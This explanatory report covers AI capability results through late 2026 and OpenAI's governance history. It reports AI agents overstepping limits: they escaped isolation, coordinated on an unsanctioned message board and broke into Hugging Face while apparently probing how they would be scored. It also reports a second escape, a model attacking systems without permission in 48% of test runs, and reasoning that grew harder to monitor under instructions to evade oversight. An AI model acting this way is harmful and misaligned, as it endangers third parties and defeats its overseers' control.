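Some of OpenAI's most impressive results have come from a model it has not released. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 research problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, mostly without a person steering it.

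On 26 October OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. It settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November (Dan Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, November 2026). The committee also said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026).

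On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic's publishing first is another sign of how close the race has become. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

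It is less clear which models produced the Yang–Mills and VP ≠ VNP proofs, so neither proof shows what a ChatGPT subscriber could do. The released Astra has produced more modest results, including two on the gaps between prime numbers.

### Surpassing humans "in most regards"

TIME's 2023 definition of AGI covers many abilities, and mathematics is only one of them. Released models now do extremely well on tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 96% on a test of graduate-level science questions. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments where the player has to work out what to do, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI changed two settings to run Astra on the puzzles, though it says the changes were not specific to that test. Greg Kamradt of the ARC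 Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said Astra had effectively reached human level on it.

These results are strong evidence that AI is better than most people at answering difficult questions. They cover few of the other things people do, and no test combines all the ways a machine might be compared with a person.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI built GDPval to measure something closer to its charter's definition of AGI. Professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare an AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties. The closest result to the GPT-4 era is GPT-4o's, at about 12%. GPT-5 scored 39% in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5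 in April 2026. OpenAI left GDPval out of its results tables for Astra, which give scores on several newer tests of professional work.

Taken at face value, the 84.9% score means the AI's work was at least as good as a professional's on most of the tasks. But the tasks come with full instructions and the necessary files, and most are a single assignment with one deliverable. They don't involve finding out what the client wants, persuading a colleague or dealing with the consequences of a mistake. GDPval also leaves out manual work, so even a perfect score would not show that AI outperforms people at most of the economy's work.

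The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a much harder test. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person more than ten hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. There is no figure for GPT-4.

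In results published a few weeks apart, GPT-5 did nearly as well as professionals on two-fifths of GDPval's tasks and failed almost all of the freelance projects. This is partly because many of the projects involve video, 3D models or audio, which language models handled badly, and partly because one serious error can spoil a project of several days. The index excludes jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, and these may be harder still. All the models in those first results are now more than a year old, and computer-aided design is one of the areas where Astra has improved on its predecessor, so 2.5% is not a reliable measure of AI in December 2026.

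Astra's other results are mixed. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and on OpenAI's internal tests it scored 50% on design tasks and 40.9% on data science. The evidence supports the claim that AI can match professionals on most well-specified tasks that produce a document or file, but not yet the claim that it can match them on most economically valuable work, which includes long projects, unclear assignments and physical jobs.

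### Working without supervision

The charter also requires autonomy. The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert, and then has an AI agent attempt them. METR fits a curve to the results, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In the usual form of that curve, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

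METR's original 2025 study put GPT-4's horizon at about five minutes. The scores for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*, a post by LessWrong user tdo (2025), and those for two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026). The newest figure, from November 2026, comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

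| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

METR has revised its tasks over time, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the growth is far too large to be explained by changes to the tasks. Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

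The exact values are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Cotra said she didn't take the number literally. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned that capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

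There is also a problem with the short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Some of the early climb from GPT-4's five-minute time horizon was therefore easier than it looks. The gains since o3 are mostly unaffected, because Fithian found that above half an hour, difficulty rose with length roughly as METR assumes.

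Even if the week-long horizon is correct, an agent can't necessarily be left alone for a week, since by definition it fails half of the tasks of that length. The horizon is much shorter when higher reliability is required. GPT-5 reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If the same ratio held for Astra, it would be 80% reliable on tasks of about a working day. That would be a remarkable change from GPT-4, but an agent that failed one in five day-long tasks would still need supervision.

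METR's longer tasks also have results that can be checked, while much of the work in a job does not. Faisal says the models still fall short of people on open-ended work that depends on judgment. Early testers of GPT-6.2 had similar complaints. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they praised it for spotting problems that other models missed, but said it also got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned assignments early. One tester reported that days of attempted improvements had left a project performing worse. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed.

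An autonomous system also has to stay within its instructions. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would attack something without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor when testers told it to evade oversight, so it may be harder to notice if a later model oversteps again.

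## What became of OpenAI's mission and governance

In December 2023 Altman said people shouldn't trust OpenAI unless it improved its governance. Over the next three years the company rebuilt its board, removed the limit on investors' returns and rewrote its contract with Microsoft. The nonprofit kept legal control throughout. After OpenAI's own agents hacked another company in July 2026, Altman promised to let in outside assessors and called for limits on how capable AI becomes.

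### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing came first. Altman and Taylor reported that Taylor and Summers oversaw it. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but kept the report private.

WilmerHale found that the old directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that their public announcement had described their reasons accurately. The directors had acted within their powers, it concluded, but they had rushed, made no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to respond, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor described the dispute to reporters as "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins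 OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

The published findings do not clear Altman. They leave open whether he had misled the directors, and a board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust even when nothing he did requires it. In May 2024 Toner finally gave some examples, saying on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Taylor responded by citing the review's finding that safety concerns had not caused the firing, which did not address her examples.

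The board said it had full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also elected three new directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, formed a committee on the mission and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### Why safety leaders left

Two months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had created in July 2023 to work out how people could control superintelligence. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI, and made no such complaint. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The trade-press article *OpenAI open to federal safety testing* attributes the resignations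 to the dissolution, but both men had announced their departures before news of the dissolution came out.

Others gave different reasons for leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August to focus on alignment research, and denied that OpenAI had failed to support it. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October because he wanted to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready.

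Leike's account is the most damaging, because he ran the team and named a specific resource OpenAI had promised the team. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticize it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and the company dropped it. Until then, former employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so the public record of why people left before May 2024 is probably incomplete.

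### The restructuring

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation and spend the proceeds on charity, but would give up control of the business, which the corporation would run. OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than it had once imagined, and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

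In April 2025 a group of former employees, academics and nonprofit leaders asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. They argued that the nonprofit's control bound OpenAI to its mission, and that no amount of charity could replace it. The attorneys general had power over the plan because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and both offices oversee charitable assets. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

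OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, OpenAI Group. That stake was worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the corporation despite its minority stake because it alone appoints the directors and can remove them at any time.

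The attorneys general attached conditions. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board, and the Foundation had a year to ensure that at least one other of its directors didn't either. OpenAI must also notify Delaware of major governance changes, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

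At an online event that week, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon explained why the committee's place in the structure matters (OpenAI, 2025). Directors of a nonprofit have a legal duty to further its mission, so they must follow the mission on safety decisions even when it costs the company money. That is a stronger protection than the December plan offered. But at the outset every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the corporation they were overseeing.

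One of them was Altman. The corporation's board can still dismiss him as chief executive, and the Foundation can replace directors who refuse to. Formally, this is at least as much power as the directors had in November 2023, but it would not stop employees from threatening to leave again.

OpenAI removed its profit cap. Altman had told staff in May that the cap made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Instead of a claim on all profits above the cap, the nonprofit now has a 26% stake and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the exchange potentially the largest theft in human history. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued that the nonprofit could now start spending, and that "great things can start happening much sooner".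 The nonprofit began with a $25 billion commitment to health and to helping society withstand the risks of AI.

Which side is right depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If it grows into an ordinary large company, investors might never have reached their caps, and the Foundation is better off with shares. If AGI is as lucrative as Altman forecasts, the critics are right, because the Foundation gave up an enormous sum.

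### The missing word "safely"

Reporters noticed in early 2026 that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission statement. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 filing, this became ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

The new wording also appears in the 2018 charter, so the change is less sinister than it sounds. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* uses it too, and adds that powerful systems must remain safe and subject to human control. The deletion of the claim that OpenAI had no need to generate a financial return is at least as significant, since the company could hardly keep telling the tax authorities this when it was about to remove its profit cap.

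### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology originally covered only systems that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it. The board could have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to the most valuable models by declaring AGI. The clause was meant to keep AGI from becoming one company's property, but it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had privately tied AGI to a system's ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, a test unrelated to the charter's definition.

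In the restructuring, OpenAI gave up the right to decide alone that it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel had verified it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI.

The companies revised the contract again in April 2026 so that the revenue payments run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's progress. This is why Brockman could say in September that AGI no longer triggered anything. The revision removed a reason to distort the definition of AGI, but it apparently also left the expert panel with nothing to decide. No other outside body is responsible for checking a claim that OpenAI has built AGI.

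### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He said they had persuaded him to donate tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit and then turned it into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI published emails in which Musk had supported a for-profit company and sought control of it, and pointed out that he now owned a competitor, xAI.

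In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while Musk's lawsuit went on. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, the judge accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI won on timing, so the court did not decide whether its leaders had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. The conditions set by the attorneys general remain the main legal constraint on how OpenAI pursues its mission.

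### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, within a year of the new safety arrangements, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it believed it had isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

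Altman was slow to sound alarmed. Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, he described the singularity as "awesome for the world", ABC News reported. By September, he called the break-in the company's biggest single wake-up call in the Fortune interview *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). By then, OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and announced new security protocols. Altman said the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning a documented argument that people can monitor and control the model.

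Another agent then escaped, this time from a training environment. In response, OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. The pauses show that the company will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. The second escape suggests the August protocols had not solved the problem.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, a little over a year after its attorney general agreed to the restructuring. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). No court has ruled on the claim.

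### Outside assessors

Outside testers usually examine a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they came from much earlier in development. On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

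On the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests for six weeks, and Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training. Goodfire is the least like an outside inspector, because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It had reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from the company.

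The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Apollo says OpenAI can't demand that it remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

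Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists tighter terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides which requests for further access to grant. Transluce also can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, so the public would learn nothing from it about an internal system of the kind Altman told TIME he expected to call AGI. Its full, unredacted findings do go to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which gives the committee a source of information independent of management, something the old board badly lacked.

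Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired by early October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what such work requires, though he also had reason to resent OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

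Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and the work they would do, but wrote that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because the assessors will see much less than Altman promised, though far more than outsiders could in 2023.

### Public control and limits on AI

Altman had proposed stronger outside control before he was fired. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), he, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that the leading labs might agree to limit how much AI's capabilities grow each year, and that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency should inspect the most powerful projects. By May 2025 he was more wary of regulation, and told a Senate hearing that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

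After the break-in, Altman returned to the idea of common rules. In September 2026 he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards, and on 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

| | May 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How fast AI's capabilities grow each year | How far superintelligence exceeds people |
| Who would check | An international authority with powers of inspection | Not specified |
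| Measure | Capability, or resources such as computing power | Perplexity |
| The public's part | People worldwide decide democratically on AI's bounds | Society decides how far AI should exceed people |
| Never building superintelligence | Risky, and very hard to enforce | Better than losing control of the future |

The later proposal sets a bolder goal but is vaguer about how to reach it. In 2023 the three men thought that stopping superintelligence might take a global surveillance regime. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build it than surrender human control. Under their proposal, labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But they don't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

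Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, called this "a fancy" way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, since a limit without a number or an inspector can't yet bind anyone. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, a cautious lab falls behind. Yet Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, drily wished someone could do something about it. On the same day, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. OpenAI's pauses likewise show that a lab can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks.

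On The a16z Show of 6 December, Altman applied the idea to recursive self-improvement. Sanders reported that he had "not super-high" confidence that OpenAI could "push the button" on it without anything going wrong for people, and that he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. He thought such limits mattered more than a rule requiring labs to release each model to the public before using it for automated research. He said it was a regretful conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". Stanciuc understood him to want an agreement among the labs, while Sanders understood him to be asking governments to impose the limits. This matters because under an agreement among labs, OpenAI would help write and police its own rules, and AGI would stay with the kind of small group that Altman had said in 2023 should not control it.
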